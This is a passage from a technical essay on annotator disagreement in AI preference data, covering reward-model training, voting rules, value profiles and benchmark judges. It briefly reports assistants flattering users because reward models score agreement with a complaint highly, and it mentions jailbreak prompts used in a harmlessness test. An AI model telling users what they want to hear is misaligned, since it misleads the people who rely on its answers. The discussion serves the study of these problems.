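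The 44 cases come from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person to have two conversations on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Participants saw up to four replies to their opening message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers chose the slider because it captures how strongly people feel, but acknowledge that it adds some noise.

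Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had scored nearly the same exchange twice, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. They found 136 inconsistencies in 683 pairs, or 20 per cent. An appendix gives 55 per cent for a larger set of 43,933 pairs. Most of those pairs are probably different replies to the same message, since PRISM's 8,011 conversations have up to four opening replies each, which makes up to 48,066 such pairs in total. People have good reason to score different replies differently, so 20 per cent is the better estimate of inconsistency.

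In 44 of the 136 cases, the message, reply and model were the same each time. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which the researchers classified as a non-attitude. They classified the conflicting scores for the neutral reply about Kanye West as a constructed preference, because that reply can seem either balanced or evasive. Another person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, which suggests that they hadn't read it properly the first time.

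These percentages don't show how common each kind of response is in PRISM, because the researchers classified only 44 cases of inconsistent ratings, which excluded stable, genuine preferences. They also classified cases partly by subject, coding greetings as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any preference somebody might have about them. But participants rated several replies together, so a greeting might have scored lower because a better one appeared beside it. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, which is far too few to show how stable people's judgments on such questions are.

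### Rewording a question about harm

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 150 prompts, most of them borderline cases. One hundred people each rated the prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible), without seeing any replies from an assistant.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to make the same request in different words. In 16.7 per cent of cases, an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Gaps that large occurred in only 5 per cent of cases for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. In another four pairs, the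 researcher judged one prompt more harmful than the other, and 7.9 per cent of annotators' ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points. Both results depend on that researcher's judgments.

The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. In the appendix's simulation with panels of five, 17 verdicts changed. That would be 11 per cent of the 150 prompts, so the higher figure is unexplained unless the simulation used fewer prompts. The paper also says that this filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but 13.2 points is the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half that.

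A more serious problem is how the researchers identified inconsistent annotators. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, compared with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. But prompts on one theme can range from mild to severe, so someone who judges each case on its details will look less consistent than someone who condemns anything on the subject. The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, which fits this explanation. Removing the other half could exclude people with a different moral outlook as well as people who answered carelessly.

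### Asking the same people twice

Repeating exactly the same comparison avoids having to decide which prompts are equivalent. Suppose annotators choose between responses A and B, and person *i* chooses A with probability *p*ᵢ each time. This probability is close to 1 for someone who firmly prefers A, close to 0 for someone who firmly prefers B, and 0.5 for someone who is indifferent and picks at random. Let *m* and *v* be the mean and variance of *p*ᵢ across people. The variance measures how much their stable preferences differ.

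Two randomly chosen people disagree if one chooses A and the other B, which has probability

*D*(different people) = 2*m*(1 − *m*).

One person gives different answers on two occasions with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). The average of *p*ᵢ² is *m*² + *v*, so averaging over everyone gives

*D*(same person) = 2(*m* − *m*² − *v*) = 2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2*v*.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

*D*(different people) − *D*(same person) = 2*v*.

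If different people disagree 40 per cent of the time and the same person disagrees with their earlier choice 25 per cent of the time, stable differences between people account for 15 points of the disagreement. The variance between people in their probability of choosing a given response is half that, or 0.075. The other 25 points come from people's own variability, and would remain even if each annotator were paired with an exact copy of themselves. If everyone were indifferent, both rates would be 50 per cent and the difference would be zero.

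The 25 per cent figure is realistic. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label them again two weeks later. They chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The formula also works for tasks with three labels if you replace 2*v* with the sum of the variances for each label. The last column below shows the results of applying it to their data.

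| Task | Different people disagree | Same person disagrees on retest | Stable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this message offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 points |
| Is this text positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 points |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 points |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 points |

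People's own inconsistency accounts for most of the disagreement in every task, including the one about offensive messages. With only 16 people, though, the differences between tasks could partly be due to chance.

The method assumes that the two judgments are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they look more consistent than they are, and the method overestimates the stable difference. A longer gap between the judgments reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, which the formula would count as noise.

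Retests can also help to identify indifference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use stored memories, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6 per cent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". This supports Zhang, Wang and colleagues' decision not to count pairs with only slight preferences as diverging. Strong preferences also call for some caution, since about a quarter of them didn't hold up after three days.

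### Stable differences in taste and interpretation

A retest shows whether someone reliably makes the same choice, but not why. A person who always prefers the shorter advice about necklaces has a stable taste. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will keep disagreeing with one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", even if they share the same values. In Abercrombie and colleagues' data, the largest stable difference was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task where values should hardly matter.

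Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the subjective items would be those on which annotators disagreed with one another but each gave the same answer when asked again. To test this, two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels were not significantly related to the annotators' agreement rates. The two researchers also often disagreed with each other; their kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task.

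A more direct approach is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference (NLI), and explained each label as they gave it. When the researchers used these explanations to sort the causes of disagreement, the result matched linguists' earlier classification of the same kind of data poorly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30). This is another reason for caution about the causes that Zhang, Wang and colleagues inferred for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In about 13 per cent of the data, people gave the same label but understood the text differently, so a unanimous vote can hide a disagreement.

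Someone who explains their choice of career advice by saying "it was easier to read" is probably expressing a taste, while "nobody should have to leave their parents for a job" expresses a value. But people's reasons for a particular choice don't always match what they say they care about in general. PRISM participants rated how important various qualities were in an assistant before using one, then rated how much those qualities had influenced their choice of reply. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two ratings, though they note that the conversations, the models or the task design could be responsible.

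Researchers can instead measure annotators' values separately and check whether those values predict their judgments. Li and colleagues gave the PluriHarms annotators short questionnaires on Schwartz's values and on moral concerns such as fairness and authority. They condensed these and other psychological measures into three factors. These factors and demographic traits together explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9 per cent once the researchers included combinations of traits.

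Values could explain a larger share of the disagreement than these figures suggest, because much of the total variation comes from some prompts being worse than others, which people can agree on. But the strongest positive predictors of harm ratings were experience of online toxicity and frequency of social media use, neither of which is a value.

Better evidence that values influenced the ratings is that the differences between annotators varied by topic. Annotators who leaned towards power and authority, and away from universalism and benevolence, reacted more strongly to sexual content but gave less weight to child harm and fairness. A general habit of giving high scores wouldn't produce that pattern. However, the effects were small, and people's views on which prompts are harmful may be a poor guide to the career advice they would want.

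### Letting annotators check their own labels

The most direct way to find mistakes is to show annotators their own work again. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 sentence pairs and write a reason for each label, producing 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, each of the four judged whether every reason, their own included, made sense for its label, without being told who wrote it.

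| Labels kept | Number | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those their own author accepted | 1,712 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those at least two of the other three accepted | 1,601 | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Annotators stood by 89 per cent of their own labels. Removing the other 11 per cent raised agreement considerably, so mistakes had caused a good part of the disagreement. But many items still had two or more labels that annotators stood by.

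Letting the other annotators decide raises agreement further, but it is a poor way to find mistakes when values are involved. Three people who all put security first might reject a fourth person's reason for preferring fulfilment, and the dataset would lose a real difference in values. The other annotators can also accept a mistake. One annotator decided that a text giving a newspaper price "as low as 5 or 6 cents" contradicted the claim that the price could be as much as $5. That annotator later rejected the label, but two of the other three accepted it.

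Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, re-analysed these data and found that the disagreement came both from difficult items and from lasting differences between people. The four annotators differed consistently in how strict they were, and some pairs accepted each other's reasoning more often than others did. The odds of an annotator departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones. Yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on the ambiguous items, so many departures from the consensus were not mistakes by the annotator's own standards.

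Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having several defensible answers than one correct one, but warn that lasting differences don't prove this. Two annotators may keep agreeing because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples, and experts may disagree with novices because they know more. Similarly, on a career question, annotators who have lost a job may consistently favour the safer option because they know how long it takes to find another. Their votes would look the same as those of people who care more about security.

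## What should a reward model learn when annotators disagree?

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when the annotators who judged it disagreed. If some of them made mistakes, the score should reflect the judgments of those who were right. If they held different values, no single score can suit everyone, and the developer has to decide what the score should represent.

### Learning from a 60/40 split

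Let *r*_A and *r*_B be the scores of two responses, and let *d* = *r*_A − *r*_B be the gap between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

A gap of zero gives 50 per cent, and the probability approaches 100 per cent as the gap grows.

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' votes as probable as possible. Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefers A. The average loss per vote is

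*L*(*d*) = −*p* log *P* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *P*),

and its slope with respect to *d* is *P* − *p*. The loss therefore falls until the predicted probability *P* reaches the true share *p*, and rises after that. Setting *P* = *p* and solving for the gap gives

*d* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the rewards for A and B is log 1.5, or about 0.41, and the reward model then predicts the same 60/40 split.

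Many developers take a majority vote before training, so the 60/40 pair is recorded as a win for A, just like a unanimous pair. The loss is then log(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), which keeps falling as the gap *d* grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice the gap stays finite because developers stop training at some point and the same parameters also have to fit other pairs. But after the vote, nothing in the training data would make this gap smaller than a unanimous pair's.

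Keeping every vote avoids that problem but doesn't show how strongly people feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong, opposite preferences, because both produce a gap of zero. Under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences.

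### How a small gap becomes one answer for everyone

After training the reward model, the developer trains the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before. The whole process is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If *π*₀(*y*) is the original probability of response *y* and *β* is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

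*π*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

If the assistant was equally likely to give A or B before training, and the reward model learned the correct gap, the odds of A after training are (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*).

| Annotators who prefer A | Assistant gives A, *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this effect as raising the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power, which corresponds to the two right-hand columns. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that with no penalty, even a 51/49 split leads to an assistant that only ever gives the majority's answer. The reward model is accurate in all of these cases.

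The 2024 paper's remedy is to change the penalty so that the assistant gives each answer in proportion to people's preferences, at least for prompts with no single correct answer. That works well for stories and product names, where variety is useful in itself. It is a poor way to give career advice. If 60 per cent of users would be best served by advice to stay in their job and 40 per cent by advice to leave, an assistant that recommends staying 60 per cent of the time, at random, gives the right advice to

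0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent

of them. Telling everyone to stay would be right for 60 per cent. To do better than that, the assistant needs to know something about the user.

### Score gaps on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn smaller reward gaps between two responses when annotators disagree about which is better. They trained Bradley–Terry models, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either majority labels or every annotator's label. On new pairs, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 0.5.

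| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The models were about as decisive on pairs with diverging preferences as on pairs where annotators agreed, whichever labels the researchers used. A second type of reward model, which predicts helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, had the same problem. When the researchers trained it on aggregated scores, the average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 0.86 where they mostly called a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on those where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

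Training on all labels made the Bradley–Terry models less confident in general, without helping them recognise contested pairs. The formula for the best gap assumes that the model can set each pair's gap freely, based on many votes. A real reward model is trained on only a few votes per pair and then has to score new responses from their text. To give a contested pair a small gap, it would have to predict from the text that people would disagree.

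Jiang and colleagues provide a different kind of test with Infinity-Chat, because 25 people judged each item. They collected 12,500 comparisons between pairs of responses and 18,750 quality scores for 750 single responses, then compared the average human judgments with the scores from six leading reward models. The correlation was substantially weaker on items where people disagreed most and among responses that people considered similarly good.

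Some of that drop would occur even with an excellent reward model. If 25 people split evenly between scores of 1 and 5, their average has a standard error of 0.4 points, compared with 0.1 if their scores typically differ from the average by half a point. A noisier average is harder to predict. Correlations also tend to fall among responses of similar quality, because there is less variation to predict. The most contested subsets of the quality scores were also small, containing 15 to 120 of the 750 responses. The finding is a good reason to distrust reward models' scores on contested responses, but it doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from the models.

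### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more theoretical result, which explains what standard training does when annotators are divided. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model. This includes their values, income, mood and reading of the instructions.

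They proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over the responses, and a model that can give each response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, responses that win more often on average must have higher scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

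Suppose annotators compare three replies to someone who is unhappy at work: stay, retrain before leaving, or leave now. Sixty per cent rank staying first, retraining second and leaving now last. The other 40 per cent rank retraining first, leaving now second and staying last.

| Reply | Against "stay" | Against "retrain" | Against "leave now" | Average (Borda count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
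| Retrain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Leave now | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A reward model trained on all the votes would score "retrain" highest, although most annotators prefer "stay" to it. Training on majority labels would put "stay" first, because most annotators prefer it to each of the other two replies. "Stay" would also come first if the annotators had never seen "leave now", so including that reply changes the winner even though nobody ranks it first.

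Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the result can also encourage dishonesty. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer "leave now" to "retrain", the average for "retrain" would fall to 40 per cent and "stay" would win.

The Borda winner isn't necessarily a bad choice here, since everyone ranks retraining first or second. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and that critics say it favours bland options over distinctive ones. An assistant trained this way would tend to give advice that few people object to, which may be less useful than advice suited to the person who asked.

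The Borda count also takes too little account of how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is a nuisance worth −1 to 80 per cent of customers and a benefit worth 10 to the rest. Its average value is

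0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2,

so including it does more good than harm, but it loses 80 per cent of comparisons. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons of this kind. In this example, though, the hidden context is a fact. An assistant that asked about family income could give each student the right information without settling any question of values.

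Later work found further problems. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which the strategy with the highest total benefit loses because it is not the best on any query. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some reward models can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen because a real reward model can't set each response's score independently, so fitting one common type of comparison can make it get another comparison wrong.

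One response to these problems is to replace scores with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant to do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons against any rival. Halpern and colleagues report that no method using anonymous Bradley–Terry comparisons can guarantee a much smaller worst-case loss of average benefit. But in the career example "stay" beats both alternatives, so Nash learning without a penalty would train the assistant to always recommend staying. A better voting rule still picks one policy for everyone, and the 40 per cent who would have preferred something else are no better off.

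### Predicting how people would divide

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another, the model gives a probability to each of several possible scores.

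They tested both versions on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion applied. A standard reward model preferred the harmful response on 25.1 per cent of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into giving one. The researchers then scored each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its predicted range, so that a response got a low score if it seemed terrible by either criterion. With the second version, this reduced the rate to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

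Judging a response by its worst plausible score makes sense when a serious objection should outweigh many mild approvals. It is less suitable for a career question, because it would favour a reply that nobody hated even if it helped nobody much.

Zhang and colleagues improved on this approach by training reward models to match the full spread of annotators' answers, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. They measured how well each model detected contested pairs by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For the single-score models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement.

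| Reward model | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 AUROC | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.663 | 0.683 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 0.648 | 0.678 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training | 0.549 | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.574 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' training | 0.615 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.684 |
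| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 | – | 0.659 |

On each dataset, the best distributional model beat the best Bradley–Terry model at detecting disagreement by about 0.16. Mean-and-variance models with the new training also predicted which response annotators preferred as accurately as standard models did.

The improvement looks larger than it is because the Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.65 means the detector ranks the two pairs correctly only about 65 times in 100. That is accurate enough to choose which pairs people should examine first, but not to decide automatically which users' requests depend on values.

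The mean-and-variance approach also has problems. Comparisons alone can't determine the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted probability unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels for the quality of individual responses. Another problem is that a normal distribution has a single peak, while *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that people's judgments often form separate clusters. Its more flexible model predicts several peaks more often when annotators disagree more.

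A reward model could correctly predict that 60 per cent of people want one answer and 40 per cent want another, but that would not show which group the current user belongs to.

### Asking the user

The simplest way for an assistant to learn a missing fact or value is to ask the user. This assumes that the user knows the answer and that it is worth interrupting them. Both are usually true for important facts, such as the user's citizenship or blood pressure. Values can be harder to ask about, because people may form a view when asked and give a different one a week later.

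Training can also discourage assistants from asking clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues had a model score replies to underspecified prompts out of 10. Replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Using scores like these as rewards would teach an assistant to avoid asking, even when a single question would clarify the request.

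An assistant can instead cover several points of view in one reply. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that picks the six most relevant values from a pool of 31, writes a comment from the perspective of each by adjusting a model's internal activations, and uses a second model to combine the comments. On health scenarios, the replies covered 31 to 44 per cent of the relevant values, depending on the second model, compared with 19 to 39 per cent for the same models unaided. More than half were still missing. A reply like this also leaves the user to weigh the different views, which is appropriate for a major decision but tiresome for a small one.

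### Giving the assistant a value profile

An assistant that already knows a user's values can take them into account without asking each time. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this with a 57-item questionnaire that measures Schwartz's 19 values. From 959 people in the United States who had completed it, they selected 152 with very different profiles. They had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice about a conflict between two values, and tested the assistant on a held-out set.

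As in their count of value conflicts, a classifier scored how relevant each value *v* was to the request (*r*ᵥ). The researchers multiplied this by *u*ᵥ, how important the value is to the user compared with that user's average:

*s*ᵥ = *u*ᵥ × *r*ᵥ.

The two values with the highest *s*ᵥ then guided the reply. If no values were relevant to a request, the assistant would give its ordinary answer. For example, it would explain compound interest to a user who strongly values tradition the same way it would to anyone else.

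GPT-4o-mini rated which values each reply expressed, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's priorities. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model. A separate model judge scored how well each reply's reasoning supported its advice.

| What guided the reply | Match with the user's values | Logical quality, out of 5 |
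|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, plus adjusted activations | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values, plus additional training for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic details made practically no difference, which is a strong argument against guessing people's values from their age or ethnicity. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile. The most effective method lowered the judge's score for logic by 0.6 points, although human raters' scores fell less, from 4.10 to 3.88.

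Readers may notice only a modest effect. In a separate check, 51 people used a six-point scale to rate how strongly replies expressed particular values. Putting the selected values in the prompt raised the rating for those values from 4.44 to 4.62. The check didn't include the more effective method, which uses additional training and might have made a bigger difference.

The match was also worst for people who prioritise self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, perhaps because the model tends to be cautious and prosocial by default. More importantly, Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether replies reflected people's values and deliberately didn't measure whether people preferred those replies. A reply can match someone's general priorities and still be bad advice, since a person who usually puts security first may have good reasons to take a risk in a particular case.

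*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices between responses, rather than from a questionnaire. This is less work for the user, but a few choices could easily reflect a liking for short replies, which the reward model might mistake for a deeper preference. Many such methods also need to know which annotator cast each vote. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tries to avoid this by learning from anonymised feedback.

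### Profiling and flattery

A record of someone's values is sensitive, whether it comes from a questionnaire or from their past conversations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that a system should use one only with informed consent that the user can withdraw. They also warn that advice matched to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, so a company or political campaign could use the same record to manipulate that person. They suggest telling users when a reply has been tailored, but they don't think any change to the method can remove the danger.

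Another objection is that personalised assistants will tell people what they want to hear. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) attributes this to reward models that score a revised answer higher just because it agrees with the user's complaint. It recommends a penalty for agreement as a starting point, and a rule that assistants revise an answer only when the user offers new evidence or a new argument.

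That rule is right for factual questions but slightly too strict for questions that depend on unstated values. A student who receives advice based on financial security may reply that worthwhile work matters more to them. This changes the best recommendation even though it adds no evidence about the job market, so the assistant should revise its advice.

A better rule is that a user's values may change the recommendation but not the facts. An assistant should give two people considering the same career change the same odds of finding work, even if it advises one to stay and the other to leave. A reward model could enforce this by holding factual claims to the same standard for everyone and using the user's values only to score the recommendation. This approach would work less well for words like "healthy" or "successful", which mix description with evaluation. It also wouldn't stop an assistant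 from stating only the true facts that suit the user, so the reward model would have to penalise important omissions.

### Matching the remedy to the disagreement

Each remedy makes an assumption about why annotators disagree, and works badly when that assumption is false.

| Why annotators disagree | Suitable remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Some made a mistake about something checkable | Majority label, or an expert's label | Most people may share the mistake |
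| They have no real preference | Keep all the votes, or leave the pair out | A majority label turns chance into a preference |
| The request leaves out a fact or has two meanings | Ask, or answer for each likely case | Too many questions |
| They like different styles | Use the user's stated or past preferences | Mistaking a taste for a value |
| They have different values, and the choice mainly affects the user | Ask, or use a value profile with consent | Profiling and flattery |
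| They have different values about what an assistant should do for anyone | One rule for everyone, chosen openly | The minority has to accept it |

Predicting a distribution is at best a partial remedy for each of these problems. It is most useful for finding contested pairs, which people can then examine to decide which remedy applies.

Value profiles are the wrong way to resolve disagreements about what an assistant should be willing to do for anyone. If annotators disagree over whether an assistant should explain how to hit a dog, consulting the user's values would give the instructions to the people who see nothing wrong with it. The dog bears the consequences, so the user's values shouldn't settle the question. The assistant needs one policy for all users, so the choice between majority rule, the Borda count and other voting rules matters. The voting rule matters much less for career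 questions, because the assistant can give different users different advice.

If a reply to a career question recommends fulfilling work but gets a pension calculation wrong, the majority label is a reasonable way to judge the calculation but a bad way to judge the recommendation. Developers would need to collect separate labels for the two, because an overall vote combines them before the reward model is trained.

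## How should benchmarks treat requests without a single right answer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of requests with a rule for scoring responses, which developers use to compare assistants. Most benchmarks count one answer to each request as correct, or one of two responses as better. When people reasonably disagree about a request, this scoring treats a difference in what they want as a difference in quality. An assistant can rank lower because its answer suits the minority, or because it asks what the user wants before answering.

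The recorded winner can also depend on who happened to vote. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one reply to a career question and 40 per cent prefer the other. If three randomly chosen people vote, the minority's favourite wins 35 per cent of the time. With 25 voters, it still wins 15 per cent of the time.

### Model judges on contested pairs

Many benchmarks rely on model judges. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model judge detects when people disagree. The researchers gave the judge pairs of responses from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, along with the judging instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and recorded how often it chose a winner rather than a tie.

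| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Some annotators significantly preferred each response | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about contested pairs as about agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it was a little less decisive about contested pairs, but the difference could be chance, since the test set was small and only about a quarter of its pairs were contested.

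Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call contested pairs ties. That seems right for an even split, but if three of four annotators prefer one response, naming it the winner is at least informative. A more serious problem is that the judge consistently favoured certain policies. When annotators were divided between a response that did what the user asked and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68 per cent of the time and refusal 18 per cent. When both responses refused, it usually favoured one that encouraged the user to seek professional help over one that just said the assistant couldn't comply. A developer who deliberately chose short refusals would therefore get lower scores, even on requests where people were split.

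The researchers then looked for contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a model judge scores responses to real user requests. They used one of their distributional reward models, which predicts the probability that an annotator would give a response each score from 1 to 5. For each response, they multiplied the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5, so the result is high only when both scores are fairly likely. They averaged this product over responses from WildBench's five top-ranked models and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, about 5 per cent of the benchmark.

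Of these 50 prompts, 21 involved a disagreement over whether to comply, and WildBench's judge favoured the complying response every time. Another eight were underspecified. In six of those, one model asked for clarification, and that model lost five times. Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors examine and remove such prompts. The method helps find candidates, but at least 21 of the 50 prompts showed neither problem. The researchers also read only the top 5 per cent, so the check can't show how many contested prompts the method missed.

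Losses like these can change a ranking. Suppose two assistants are equally good, but one asks for clarification on a tenth of prompts and wins only one in six of those comparisons. Its overall win rate is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (1/6) ≈ 46.7 per cent,

which puts it almost seven points behind its rival.

### Supplying the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues keep underspecified queries but tell the judge more about the user. For each of the 1,881 queries that three models had agreed needed more context, a model wrote follow-up questions with several possible answers. For someone making a pumpkin pie, one question asks about dietary restrictions and offers "vegan" and "gluten-free" among the answers. The researchers kept only questions that all three models considered important, an average of 9.3 per query. When 251 people checked a sample, they found about three quarters of the questions important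 and about 90 per cent of the answer sets realistic.

GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question, so that together the answers described a consistent user. The researchers compared three settings:

| Setting | Does the assistant see the context? | Does the judge see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluation | No | No |
| Implicit context discovery | No | Yes |
| Adaptive evaluation | Yes | Yes |

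Context raised agreement between judges by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. All the gains among model judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six gains among human judges was. Agreement is the average share of judges who gave the most popular verdict, which is fairly high even for random votes. If three people voted at random, each choosing the first response 40 per cent of the time, the second 40 per cent and a tie 20 per cent, their agreement would average about 65 per cent. Without context, the human judges averaged only 66 to 71 per cent, so a gain of a few points is more substantial than it sounds.

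Some of that gain may come from the procedure rather than the context. Judges who saw the context had to check whether each response satisfied each of the user's answers before giving a verdict, and a shared checklist would probably make their verdicts more alike. These judges also gave fewer reasons based on style, by 5 to 7 points.

The table below shows how often each assistant won, with the first-named assistant's percentage first. Ties make up the rest.

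| Assistants | Setting | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Standard | 40–49 | 39–53 |
| | Implicit context | 41–51 | 54–46 |
| | Adaptive | 53–33 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Standard | 59–38 | 47–47 |
| | Implicit context | 46–36 | 45–55 |
| | Adaptive | 56–24 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Standard | 39–54 | 55–39 |
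| | Implicit context | 37–50 | 47–53 |
| | Adaptive | 49–34 | 64–36 |

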